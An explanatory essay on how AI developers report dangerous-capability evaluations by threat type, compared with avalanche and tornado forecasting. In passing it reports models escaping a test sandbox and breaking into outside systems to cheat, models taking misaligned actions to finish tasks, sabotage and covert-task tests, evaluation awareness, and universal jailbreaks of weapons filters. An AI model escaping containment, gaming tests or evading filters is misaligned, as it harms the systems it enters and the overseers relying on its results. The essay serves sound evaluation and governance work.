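# Reporting Dangerous-Capability Evaluations by Threat Type, with Likelihood, Severity and Confidence

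## What an evaluation report by threat type contains

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help cause serious harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Government institutes and independent groups run similar tests, and many of these testers publish their results. Some of the reports are organized by *threat type*, meaning a distinct route to serious harm, with separate evidence and a separate conclusion for each type. The conclusion about biological weapons can therefore differ from the one about cyberattacks, even for the same model.

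### Capability evaluations

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. This effort, which includes prompting, tools and extra training, is called *elicitation*. A model that fails a hacking task after a one-line instruction may pass it once it has a command line, more time and a few worked examples.

Evaluators choose their tests based on a *threat model*, a description of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three common methods. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe enough to release. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that an attacker must have to cause the harm,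 such as laboratory technique, and evaluators test whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, the most extensive of the three, novices might work through a harmless stand-in for the core steps of a weapons project, some with the model and some without. Evaluators then compare the two groups' success rates to measure the model's *uplift*, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing the task.

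Developers compare the results with *capability thresholds*, the levels at which they have said they will add safeguards. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

### System cards and risk reports

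Most published test results appear in a *system card*, the document a developer issues with a model to describe that model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is typical. Its overall conclusion on catastrophic risk is that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison may well be true, but it leaves open how dangerous the most capable model is.

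In a *risk report*, a developer judges the overall risk, considering its models and safeguards together. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tried out the format on a single danger, harmful action by the models themselves. It was published with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The first full version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covered the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic now promises such a report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

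The two documents overlap, since both contain threat models, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Anthropic's policy also requires a risk analysis outside the regular cycle when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, a risk report adds an assessment of the total risk and the company's reasons for proceeding. In early 2026, they knew of no other frontier company that explained itself in this structured way. They also observed that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, since it sets its own goals and decides what to redact.

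### Capability, propensity, likelihood and severity

Reports often conflate four things that need separate assessments. *Capability* is what the model can do. *Propensity* is how often it does something without being told to. *Likelihood* is the probability of a stated event in a stated period under stated conditions, and *severity* is how much harm the event would cause.

A model can have a much lower test score than another and still pose a greater risk to a hospital. In a hypothetical example, model A solves 90 of 100 hacking puzzles from student contests. The puzzles contain no defenders who might notice an intruder, and the developer offers the model only to thirty vetted security staff at a bank and logs their sessions. Model B breaks into 15 of 100 copies of a real hospital network, but anyone can download it, it has no safeguards, and each attempt costs two dollars. If attempts succeed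 independently, ten attempts on the same hospital have a 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, chance of at least one break-in. Real attempts would tend to fail for shared reasons, so the true figure would be lower.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from a Washington think tank, compares two biology findings. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. Even so, the first number alone does not measure danger, because getting from a good protocol to a virus also takes materials, manual skill and working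 through repeated failures.

Difficulty can also be confused with severity. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an attacker's money, skill and equipment to a ladder to which AI adds rungs. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. For example, a cheap, easy attack can still kill people.

A report needs to cover a model's propensity to misbehave separately from its capabilities, because a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user asks and can also misbehave without much consequence. In one 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had seen a model willing to take misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend, to finish difficult tasks. The company nonetheless judged that this tendency did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. Whether that judgement was sound depends on access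 and monitoring, which a count of bad actions does not measure. Capability and propensity combined in July 2026 when, as CSIS recounts, models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems for material that helped them cheat on the test.

### The parts of an entry

A full entry has seven parts, arranged in the order of the reasoning: threat model, test evidence, safeguards, likelihood, severity, confidence, and what would change the judgement. Published reports include most of this material but divide it differently. Anthropic's February report described the threat model, the models concerned, their capabilities and the safeguards, then gave an overall rating and plans for monitoring.

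The threat model comes first because it determines what counts as evidence. "Cyberattack" is too broad to test, but "a criminal group without specialist staff uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems" specifies an actor, a route and an outcome, so evaluators can ask which step the group could not manage alone.

Test evidence should include the results and enough of the method to interpret them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) for an international network of evaluation bodies, lists the minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest. The purpose is easy to overlook, but it matters because a test of how a model answers an ordinary user's single question gives little guidance about an attacker who rephrases the request several hundred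 times.

Safeguards are the measures a developer puts between a capability and the harm it could cause, such as filters on harmful requests, vetting of users, monitoring, and protection of the model's files against theft. An entry should list the safeguards and cover how well they work in practice, because a safeguard can exist but be switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, covers one such case. The gap lasted eleven months, and in the same risk report Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

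A likelihood estimate depends heavily on the conditions attached to it. Anthropic's February entry on sabotage, the threat that a model tampers with the organisation that uses it, contained two illustrative cases. The company would consider serious impact very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. Neither estimate is a number, but a reader can at least see what it depends on.

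A likelihood also needs a baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, and *absolute risk* is the total risk of an outcome, whatever its source. Usage of these terms varies. CSIS compares a model with the tools an attacker already has. In February, Anthropic measured marginal risk against other developers' AI systems and defined absolute risk as the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. By July, its policy also used "absolute" for the risk remaining after its own safeguards. A model can add little risk by any of these comparisons while the total risk remains alarming.

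A report should state how much harm a threat could cause, to whom, and on what scale. The word "catastrophic" alone covers a wide range of harm. For novel biological and chemical weapons, a footnote in Anthropic's policy narrows it to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Severity is harder to describe for sabotage, because the damage may be an increase in the probability of a later disaster. Anthropic gave the example of a 50% proportional rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which it counted as about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself.

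*Confidence* is how good the evidence behind a judgement is, and a report needs to state it separately from the likelihood. Two teams can both estimate a 5% chance of an attack, one from years of relevant incidents and the other from an afternoon's discussion. Statistical error is only part of the uncertainty. ISED calculates that if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, a 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. That range allows for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for the possibility that the questions measured the wrong skill, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. The first part of the CSIS series lists such recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, among the reasons why misbehaviour is hard to predict. In February Anthropic rated one of its threats "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which states both likelihood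 and confidence, though in a single line.

The last part, what would change the judgement, is the one that developers most often leave implicit. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to stating it in a section on limitations, which includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and that evaluation awareness is more common, than the company believes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company admits many of its other claims would also fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. Outsiders therefore know which finding to look for. An entry on hospital attacks could be more concrete by naming a test result, a failed safeguard or a type of incident that would raise the estimate.

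### Who reads an entry

Inside a developer, the report's readers decide whether to release, restrict or withhold a model. They need to know whether it has crossed a threshold and which safeguard the conclusion rests on. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the release decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the policy also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so the choice of baseline can determine whose approval is needed.

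Regulators need stable definitions and a clear statement of who ran the tests and who paid for them, so that they can check whether a developer has met its obligations and how its claims compare with those of its competitors. They may also need details that would be unsafe to publish. ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for the general public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that must fix the fault, so one entry may exist in several versions.

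Outside researchers want to check the argument, which they can do only if the report gives the steps behind its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, the danger that AI will make technical progress too fast for societies to cope with. Anthropic had rated this risk very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. Because the risk had its own entry, METR could criticise that entry without criticising the others.

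People preparing defences, such as a hospital's security team or a company that synthesises DNA to order, need to know which attackers have gained ability, which obstacle the model weakens and which obstacles remain. They are less interested in the model itself than the report's other readers are. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening. Such a safeguard might be screening DNA orders in biology, or giving defenders early access to capable models in cybersecurity. Timing also matters, because changing a procedure may take them months.

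If all of them received only one number, such as a danger score of 6 out of 10, the release team could not tell whether to fix the model or its filters, and the regulator could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. METR would have had no argument to review. The hospital would not know whether the 6 came from cyberattack or from biology, or whether it meant a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster.

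Rating each threat separately is better, but a one-word rating can still leave out important information. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On Mowshowitz's reading of the report, the company's claims still pointed to a very low risk, and it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Someone who sees only the new rating cannot tell whether the models had become more dangerous or the company less sure of its evidence, and so cannot tell whether stronger safeguards or better tests are needed.

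## How avalanche and storm forecasters report a hazard

Avalanche forecasters publish a one-word danger rating, and beneath it they state what kind of avalanche to expect, where, how likely it is and how big it could be. Storm forecasters in the United States give separate probabilities for tornadoes, wind and hail, and since March 2026 they have also given a separate intensity level. Both professions have had years to learn when this kind of format helps and when it misleads.

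### The Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard

Most North American avalanche forecasters use the Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard. *A Conceptual Model of Avalanche Hazard* (Statham, Haegeli and colleagues, 2010) presented an early version, designed to follow how experts already reasoned. A full version appeared in 2018. The model was in everyday use by then, according to Hordowick's thesis, *Understanding Avalanche Problem Assessments* (2022), for which she interviewed 22 Canadian forecasters. Training courses in Canada and the United States had taught it since 2008.

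A forecaster begins with the type of avalanche, or *avalanche problem*. The model has nine types, and most of them are slabs, cohesive sheets of snow that break away over a weaker layer. A storm slab is new snow. A wind slab is snow that wind has packed onto sheltered slopes. A persistent slab rests on a layer, often of buried frost crystals, that can stay weak for weeks, and a deep persistent slab rests on a similar layer further down. The other types are wet slabs, glide slabs (where the whole snowpack slides on the ground), dry loose snow, wet loose snow, and cornices (overhanging lips of snow along ridges).

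The type comes first, as the threat model does in an AI evaluation, because it determines which evidence is useful. Thumlert's 2024 workshop paper, *The Four Key Components of the Physical Hazard Posed by Snow Avalanches*, adds that forecasters can use the type to judge where the danger lies, how long it may last, and how the snow will respond to weather, skiers or explosives.

Forecasters then give the problem's location, which in a public bulletin means the elevation and the direction the slope faces. A wind slab problem might exist only above the treeline on slopes facing north to east.

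The forecaster judges likelihood by combining two simpler judgements. *Sensitivity to triggers* is how small a push would release the avalanche. It is rated, from least to most sensitive, as unreactive, stubborn, reactive or touchy. *Spatial distribution* is how much of the terrain has the problem and how easily an observer can find signs of it. It is rated as isolated, specific or widespread. The 2018 model combines them as follows.

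| Sensitivity to triggers | Isolated | Specific | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchy | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
| Reactive | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| Stubborn | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Unreactive | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Forecasters can rate an avalanche "likely" because a touchy slab sits in a few isolated spots or because a less sensitive slab covers more slopes. A guide who knows the isolated spots can avoid them, so she needs the slab's sensitivity and distribution as well as the likelihood rating.

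The last step is size, which the Canadian scale rates from 1 to 5 by destructive potential. A size 1 avalanche is relatively harmless to people, size 2 can kill a person, size 3 can destroy a car or a wooden house, size 4 can destroy several buildings, and size 5 can destroy a village. The typical mass grows tenfold with each level, from 100 tonnes at size 2 to 100,000 tonnes at size 5. The model deliberately leaves out who or what is exposed, so an avalanche that fills an empty valley can still be a size 4.

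The forecaster can then draw each problem as an ellipse on a chart of likelihood against size, where the ellipse's extent shows the uncertainty. In one of Thumlert's examples, persistent slabs are "possible" at anything from size 2 to size 4, so their ellipse stretches along the size axis. Storm slabs are close to size 2 but range from "likely" to "almost certain", so their ellipse stretches along the likelihood axis.

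A forecaster may draw a long ellipse because the snowpack holds several weak layers that could produce avalanches of very different sizes, or because there were few observations that week. Thumlert distinguishes a complicated snowpack, which he counts as part of the hazard, from missing data, which lowers confidence in the rating. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the shape of the ellipse, so it helps somewhat that Canadian public bulletins also indicate the forecaster's confidence.

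### A bulletin with two avalanche problems

Suppose a forecaster puts both of Thumlert's problems into a bulletin for a Saturday in January. Thirty centimetres of snow have fallen since Thursday, and a layer of frost crystals lies about a metre down. The storm slab problem covers all slopes above the treeline, and the persistent slab problem covers shaded slopes near the treeline. The forecaster rates the danger "considerable", the third of five levels, and would have chosen that level for either problem alone.

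A skier should respond to the two problems differently. New snow often bonds within a few days, so much of the storm slab danger may be gone by Tuesday. Until then, the skier can watch for cracks shooting out from the skis, test small slopes with nothing dangerous below them, and stay off steep slopes where even a small slide would carry someone over a cliff.

Waiting until Tuesday may not help much with the persistent slab. Twenty people can ski the slope safely before the twenty-first crosses a thin spot in the slab and releases all of it. A skier can also trigger the slab from gentler ground some distance away. Other people's tracks are therefore poor evidence of safety, and the sensible response is to choose gentle terrain, well clear of the paths of large avalanches, perhaps for several weeks.

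Someone who read only the "considerable" rating might find the new snow well bonded on Tuesday, wrongly conclude that the danger had eased, and go on to a shaded slope where the other problem had not changed.

Forecasters also set the overall rating using judgement that readers cannot reconstruct. European services have a matrix to guide forecasters from avalanche problems to a danger level, but North American forecasters have no formula for this. The 2018 model has no rating scale of its own and no advice on combining several problems. Hordowick describes a 2019 analysis of Canadian bulletins in which Clark found that forecasters had assigned different danger levels to problems with the same likelihood and size, depending on the avalanche type and the elevation.

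### The meaning of "likely"

The likelihood words have caused more trouble than the size scale. Thumlert, Stefan and Langeland pointed out in *Assessing and Communicating Likelihood and Probability of Snow Avalanches* (International Snow Science Workshop, 2024) that the profession had never agreed on what the terms mean in numbers. In an earlier survey, avalanche professionals attached widely different probabilities to the same words.

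Part of the difficulty is that the 2018 model defines likelihood as the chance of an avalanche releasing within a specific location and period, so a larger location has a higher likelihood under identical snow conditions. If each of 100 slopes has a 1% chance of releasing, and the slopes are independent, the chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Forecasters adjust for this by instinct. The 2018 paper accepted that a 1% chance on a single slope could count as "likely" and a 10% chance across a whole region as "unlikely", so a reader comparing the two words would think the 1% chance was the higher one.

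Thumlert and his co-authors propose a different definition, which is the chance that the start zones under assessment will release within the forecast period, regardless of avalanche size. A start zone is the part of a slope where an avalanche begins, and only those where the forecaster expects the problem to exist are counted. Their scale assigns numbers to its terms, as climate scientists and intelligence analysts have done with theirs. "Very likely" is above 75%, "likely" is 50 to 75%, "fair chance" is 5 to 50%, "unlikely" is 0.1 to 5%, and "highly unlikely" is below 0.1%. A sixth term, "excluded", is for events as close to impossible as a forecaster can imagine, around one in a million.

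Each likelihood band also corresponds to a range of release rates. In a valley with about 100 start zones, 16 of which have wind slabs, a forecaster who calls wind slab avalanches "likely" expects 8 to 12 of those 16 to release. If she sees only one avalanche, she has reason to doubt her assessment. For a single slope, where such a count is impossible, the paper suggests imagining many days with conditions just like today's and asking on how many of them the slope would release.

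The proposal would also change the word used for a given set of conditions. A reactive slab in specific places is "likely" under the 2018 table but would have a "fair chance" under the proposed version.

The authors doubt their own numbers, and data from around Davos, Switzerland, support that doubt. Records covering 20 years show few avalanches on an average day, even when the danger rating was high. A satellite study of two extreme avalanche periods there found activity in only 13% of the potential release areas. That study measured area instead of counting start zones, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a forecaster who used the scale strictly would rarely write "likely". Lowering the bands would create a different problem, because most people understand "likely" as more than 50%. Language also affects how people interpret the terms. The authors think that "fair chance"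 might suggest 70 to 90% in Norway and roughly even odds in North America.

The likelihood of an avalanche also depends on the trigger. On a calm day with a buried weak layer, an avalanche may be unlikely to start naturally but likely if someone skis across the middle of the slope. Guides who read the second estimate tend to keep their groups off the slope, and the season may end without an avalanche there. Thumlert and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell whether the estimate was right.

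### Inconsistent use of the avalanche problems

Forecasters would still disagree to some extent even if they used clearer words. Hordowick reviews several attempts to measure this disagreement. In 2016, Lazar and colleagues gave forecasters identical data on snow, weather and recent avalanches, and people working in the same office still chose different danger ratings. The ratings varied comparatively widely when the scenario had snow building up gradually over a deep weak layer. In a 2018 comparison of neighbouring services in the Canadian Rockies, some changes in the published avalanche problems coincided with a change of shift, so a skier could have mistaken a change of forecaster for a change in the snow.

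Her interviews help explain the pattern. All eleven forecasters who discussed when to add a storm slab problem said they considered wind, but the wind speeds they associated with the problem covered the whole possible range, and some disagreed about whether wind strong enough to move snow ruled it out. They agreed more closely about weak layers. The model defines a storm slab as lying on a weak layer that heals quickly, yet forecasters regularly treated a long-lasting weak layer as a reason to add the problem. Many preferred to publish a storm slab first and change it to a persistent slab later.

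Some differences come from climate and terrain, and others from decisions about communication. Canadian bulletins have room for at most three problems, and forecasters often merge similar ones to keep the message simple. Forecasters at one agency, Kananaskis, tended to put storm slabs under the label "wind slab", while those at the other agencies tended to put wind slabs under "storm slab". Forecasters also disagreed about whether to replace a technically correct label with one that the public would find easier to follow. One of them told Hordowick that they "consider every problem and every situation as a communication problem".

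Forecasters who reason differently do not always produce different forecasts. In a 1974 Colorado study, four forecasters recorded the factors behind their daily forecasts over a winter. Only one of the 31 relevant factors, wind, was common to all four, but their forecasts were about equally accurate. Avalanche data are quite redundant, so people can reach the same conclusion from different factors. Inconsistency among forecasters does more harm when it affects the published label, because readers use the label to choose their precautions.

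### Separate probabilities for tornadoes, wind and hail

The Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe thunderstorms for the US National Weather Service, avoids some of these difficulties by defining its probabilities in advance. According to *SPC Convective Outlooks*, its guide to the current format, forecasters publish separate probabilities for tornadoes, wind and hail for the current day and the next. Each is the chance of a severe event within 25 miles of a given point during the outlook period. A severe event is any tornado, winds of at least 58 miles per hour, or hail at least an inch across.

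The guide also gives a baseline, without which a 15% chance of a tornado might sound low. The normal daily chance is only slightly above 2% even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country at the worst time of year, so a 15% forecast is about seven times the normal peak.

The center gives less detail for later days. For the third day, forecasters combine the three hazards into a single probability. For days four to eight, they mark only areas that reach 15% or 30%. If no area reaches 15%, they must state why, using one of two phrases. "Potential too low" means that severe storms at that level appear highly unlikely. "Predictability too low" means that such storms may be possible, but the forecast scenarios differ too much for forecasters to say whether or where they will occur. A blank map would not show which reason applied. Similarly, when Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low", readers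 could not tell whether the danger had grown or the evidence had weakened.

The Storm Prediction Center's *Day 1 Convective Outlook* (2026) for 26 May, issued at 1 a.m., covered the 24 hours from 7 a.m. local time. It placed the main risk in parts of west and southwest Texas, where forecasters expected large hail, severe gusts and a couple of tornadoes. By 11:29 a.m., storms were already under way in west Texas, and the *Day 1 Convective Outlook* (2026) issued at that time placed the main risk from southwest into south-central Texas. Forecasters issue the current day's outlook five times, so they can correct a mistake within hours.

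The center also uses published tables to convert the probabilities and intensity levels into one of five danger categories: marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate or high. On average, some part of the country reaches at least "slight" on about 200 days a year, and "high" on only two or three.

### The 2026 change to storm intensity

Until March 2026, forecasters could mark intensity on the map only by hatching areas where the chance of a "significant" event was at least 10%. For tornadoes, "significant" meant EF2 or stronger on the EF scale, which rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they cause. *Adding Intensity Information to SPC Outlooks*, a presentation by Bentley, the center's warning coordinator, describes two faults in this system. The hatching looked the same whether forecasters feared an EF2 or an EF5, and they could not use it for a day with few storms but a real possibility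 of a violent one, because the probability of a significant event would be below 10%.

Forecasters now separately estimate how strong a tornado could be if one occurs. They do the same for wind and hail, judging mainly from the storm environment and the kind of storm they expect. Bentley summarizes the levels roughly as follows.

| Intensity level | Tornado | Wind | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None marked | Mostly EF0 to EF1 | Mostly below 74 mph | Mostly under 2 inches |
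| 1 | Reasonable maximum EF2 | Peak gusts of 74 mph or more | Largest over 2 inches |
| 2 | Reasonable maximum EF3 | Long-lived, organized windstorm possible | Largest over 3.5 inches |
| 3 | Reasonable maximum EF4 | Extreme long-lived windstorm | Not used |

Readers can easily mistake a "reasonable maximum" for the expected strength. Normally, about 15% of tornadoes reach EF2. At level 3, the most dangerous setting, nearly 40% do, so most are still weaker than EF2. The increase is largest for tornadoes of EF4 or above, which become 37 times as likely as usual.

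Because the intensity level is conditional, a reader can combine it with the probability. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a tornado nearby, at intensity level 3. If at most one tornado occurs, the chance of one rated EF2 or stronger is about 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. If the forecast gave the same 10% but marked no intensity level, that chance would be below 1.5%. The National Weather Service says it separates probability from intensity because a day with many moderate wind reports needs different preparations from a day with one or two extreme storms.

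The five categories remain, but each can now cover more situations. For tornadoes, Bentley counts nine combinations that produce "enhanced", up from three, including a 5% chance of a tornado that could reach EF3 and a 60% chance of mostly weak tornadoes. A 45% tornado probability with no marked intensity used to be "high" and is now "enhanced", so Bentley's assurance that an enhanced risk means the same in 2026 as in 2025 is only loosely true. An emergency manager who planned around the category alone would prepare differently in the two years for the same forecast.

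The center began trials of the new levels in 2019. From late 2021, its forecasters produced the levels internally and compared them with the storms that followed. In January, *Service Change Notice 26-11* (Bunting, 2026) described the coming changes for users, including new 75% and 90% levels for wind probability. In March, Bentley told the Virginia public radio station WVTF that the center had published the levels only after its verification data looked very good (*Storm Prediction Center adds new intensity information to outlooks*, 2026).

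### Why these forecasts can work

That kind of testing requires many storms, and the most severe days are the rarest. Bentley's team used 20 years of tornado records to define the intensity levels, and a forecaster who misjudges one day's hail can soon forecast hail again. Even so, the Storm Prediction Center warns that its intensity distributions are targets over many events and will probably not match any single one.

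Avalanche forecasters also revise their assessment of the snow throughout a season, but their feedback is less complete because storms can hide the mountains and nobody watches every slope.

Where observations are lacking, forecasters can draw on their understanding of physics, such as how wind and new snow build a slab or which types of storm can produce giant hail. This understanding has limits. Towell compared modelled weather and snow conditions with published bulletins from Glacier National Park in Canada. New snowfall helped predict when forecasters would add a storm slab problem, as expected, but the modelled conditions could not explain when they removed persistent problems. According to Thumlert and colleagues, the science of how avalanches release is still too incomplete for exact prediction, so likelihood remains a matter of expert judgement.

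Snow and thunderstorms do not react to a forecast. Thumlert observes that the physical hazard stays the same however much forecasters know about it. Skiers do react, and when they avoid a slope they change both the number of accidents and the evidence available afterwards, but they do not change the strength of the weak layer beneath the snow.

Forecasters of AI misuse have far less to rely on. Nobody has 20 years of records of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, and a criminal group can read a published report, learn which attacks a developer has guarded against, and try a different one.

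## Which threats get an entry, and what the rules ask of it

AI developers have no common list of threats to report on, unlike avalanche forecasters, who choose from nine types of avalanche, and American storm forecasters, who report on a fixed set of three hazards. Each AI company decides in its own safety framework which threats it will analyse, and the lists in European and American rules only partly match the companies' lists. A report whose entries are all accurate can therefore still give no warning of a threat that its publisher left out.

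### How the lists differ

Anthropic's policy has four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It also names several research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet given the full set of thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. It also covers models that might evade human control, though in a more exploratory way.

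Companies with the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every company that signs it to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattack; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

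| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two entries, known and novel | Tracked | Covered | Named risk |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No entry | Research category | Covered | Named risk |
| Cyberattack by users | No entry | Tracked | Covered | Named risk |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of automated research | Tracked | Covered | Part of loss of control |
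| Models acting against human control | Sabotage | Research categories | Exploratory | Loss of control |
| Manipulation of people | No entry | Not tracked | Covered | Named risk |

Similar headings can cover different threats. The EU's "loss of control" category includes both a model that resists being shut down and one that improves other AI systems on its own, which Anthropic would divide between sabotage and automated research. Someone who compared one company's "loss of control" rating with another's "sabotage" rating would therefore be comparing different things. Skiers face a similar problem when they cross between avalanche forecast regions, because one may prefer the label "wind slab" and another "storm slab".

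Developers also change their own headings. In March 2025, according to the version history of its policy, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels and added a threshold for weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons. The February 2026 version covered weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but the policy now includes consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A later rating under the same heading therefore appears to cover more events, and a reader who sees it rise should check the definition before concluding that the models have become more dangerous.

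### The February 2026 summary table

Anthropic's February report opens with a table that has six rows and a column for each of its four threats. A condensed version follows.

| | Sabotage by AI models | Automated research | Known chemical and biological weapons | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A model tampers with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it, which raises the risk of a later catastrophe | Very fast technical progress upsets the balance of power, or serves an AI's dangerous goals | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain weapons | Moderately resourced teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes |
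| Models | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Use and capabilities | Heavy use inside Anthropic; no sign of consistent dangerous goals | Good at long programming tasks; far from automating all research | Extensive knowledge in Opus 4.6, noticeably less in Sonnet 4 | Not yet enough to help well-resourced teams, or to bring novices to this level |
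| Safeguards | Monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Filters, vetting of users, rewards for reported weaknesses, protection against theft; fewer for Sonnet 4 | Monitoring of capabilities |
| Next steps | Better assessments for models that are better at subversion | New tests, as models outgrow the old ones | Watching for new ways around the filters | Possibly extending the filters |
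| Overall rating | Very low, though not negligible | Very low | Very low, though not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the threat model row, the source of harm differs by column. In the two weapons columns, people misuse the model. In the sabotage column, the model itself causes the harm, either by pursuing a dangerous goal or by making an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. For automated research, the source could be an authoritarian government with a sudden technical lead or the AI systems themselves. That makes it harder to identify the step an evaluator should test.

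The second row lists two models under known weapons because Anthropic uses two levels of safeguards. Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had the stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4 was the most capable model with only the basic safeguards. The entry therefore needs one argument that the safeguards on Opus 4.6 work and another that Sonnet 4 is too weak to need the stronger safeguards.

The next two rows, on capabilities and safeguards, together indicate what each rating depends on. The ratings for automated research and novel weapons depend almost entirely on what the model cannot do, while the rating for known weapons depends mostly on the safeguards. The sabotage rating depends on an absence of dangerous goals, limits on the model's ability to act covertly, and safeguards that Anthropic calls "relatively modest".

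The row on next steps contains plans but does not state which findings would change a rating. The sabotage chapter does list circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is a new model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task unnoticed. Another is the use of a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour.

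The table has no row for severity, and it includes likelihood only as part of the final rating. The chapters discuss each in its own paragraphs. Anthropic wrote that the stakes in automated research could be a multiple of those in any other threat model it discussed, and that its staff had not agreed on a specific likelihood. Automated research has the lowest of the four ratings, so someone who reads only the table would not learn that its stakes could be the highest.

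### The same rating for one company and for all

Under its rules, Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk of each threat and the absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer acted as Anthropic does. In February, the two assessments were the same for all four threats. Each chapter rates the marginal risk, then states that Anthropic believes the rating also holds for the industry as a whole.

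This is possible partly because the ratings are words rather than numbers. Suppose that ten developers each independently add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. A company could call both figures "very low", although one is about ten times the other.

Neither assessment covers a third quantity, the risk from the industry as it is, including developers with weaker safeguards. If another company offers an equally capable model without filters, the actual danger could be high even though Anthropic adds little to it and a world in which everyone copied Anthropic would be fairly safe.

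Anthropic addresses part of this problem in a separate chapter. Building powerful models may help competitors build similar ones sooner, for instance if they train on the answers of Anthropic's models in violation of its terms of service, or if its work attracts investment to the industry. The company calls such effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk but does not rate them.

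### Why known and novel weapons need separate entries

The entry on known weapons covers people with modest resources who try to make an agent that already exists. Anthropic could not rule out that its more capable models would significantly help someone with basic technical training. It still rated the risk "very low but not negligible", because filters check requests and answers in real time and making a biological weapon takes months.

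An attacker would probably need dozens of answers over that period, so a trick that gets past the filters once is of limited use. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on nearly any question in a field. It offered outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new one, and it knew of none that had become public since it introduced the upgraded filters in May 2025. Fixing the ones researchers reported privately took longer than the company had hoped.

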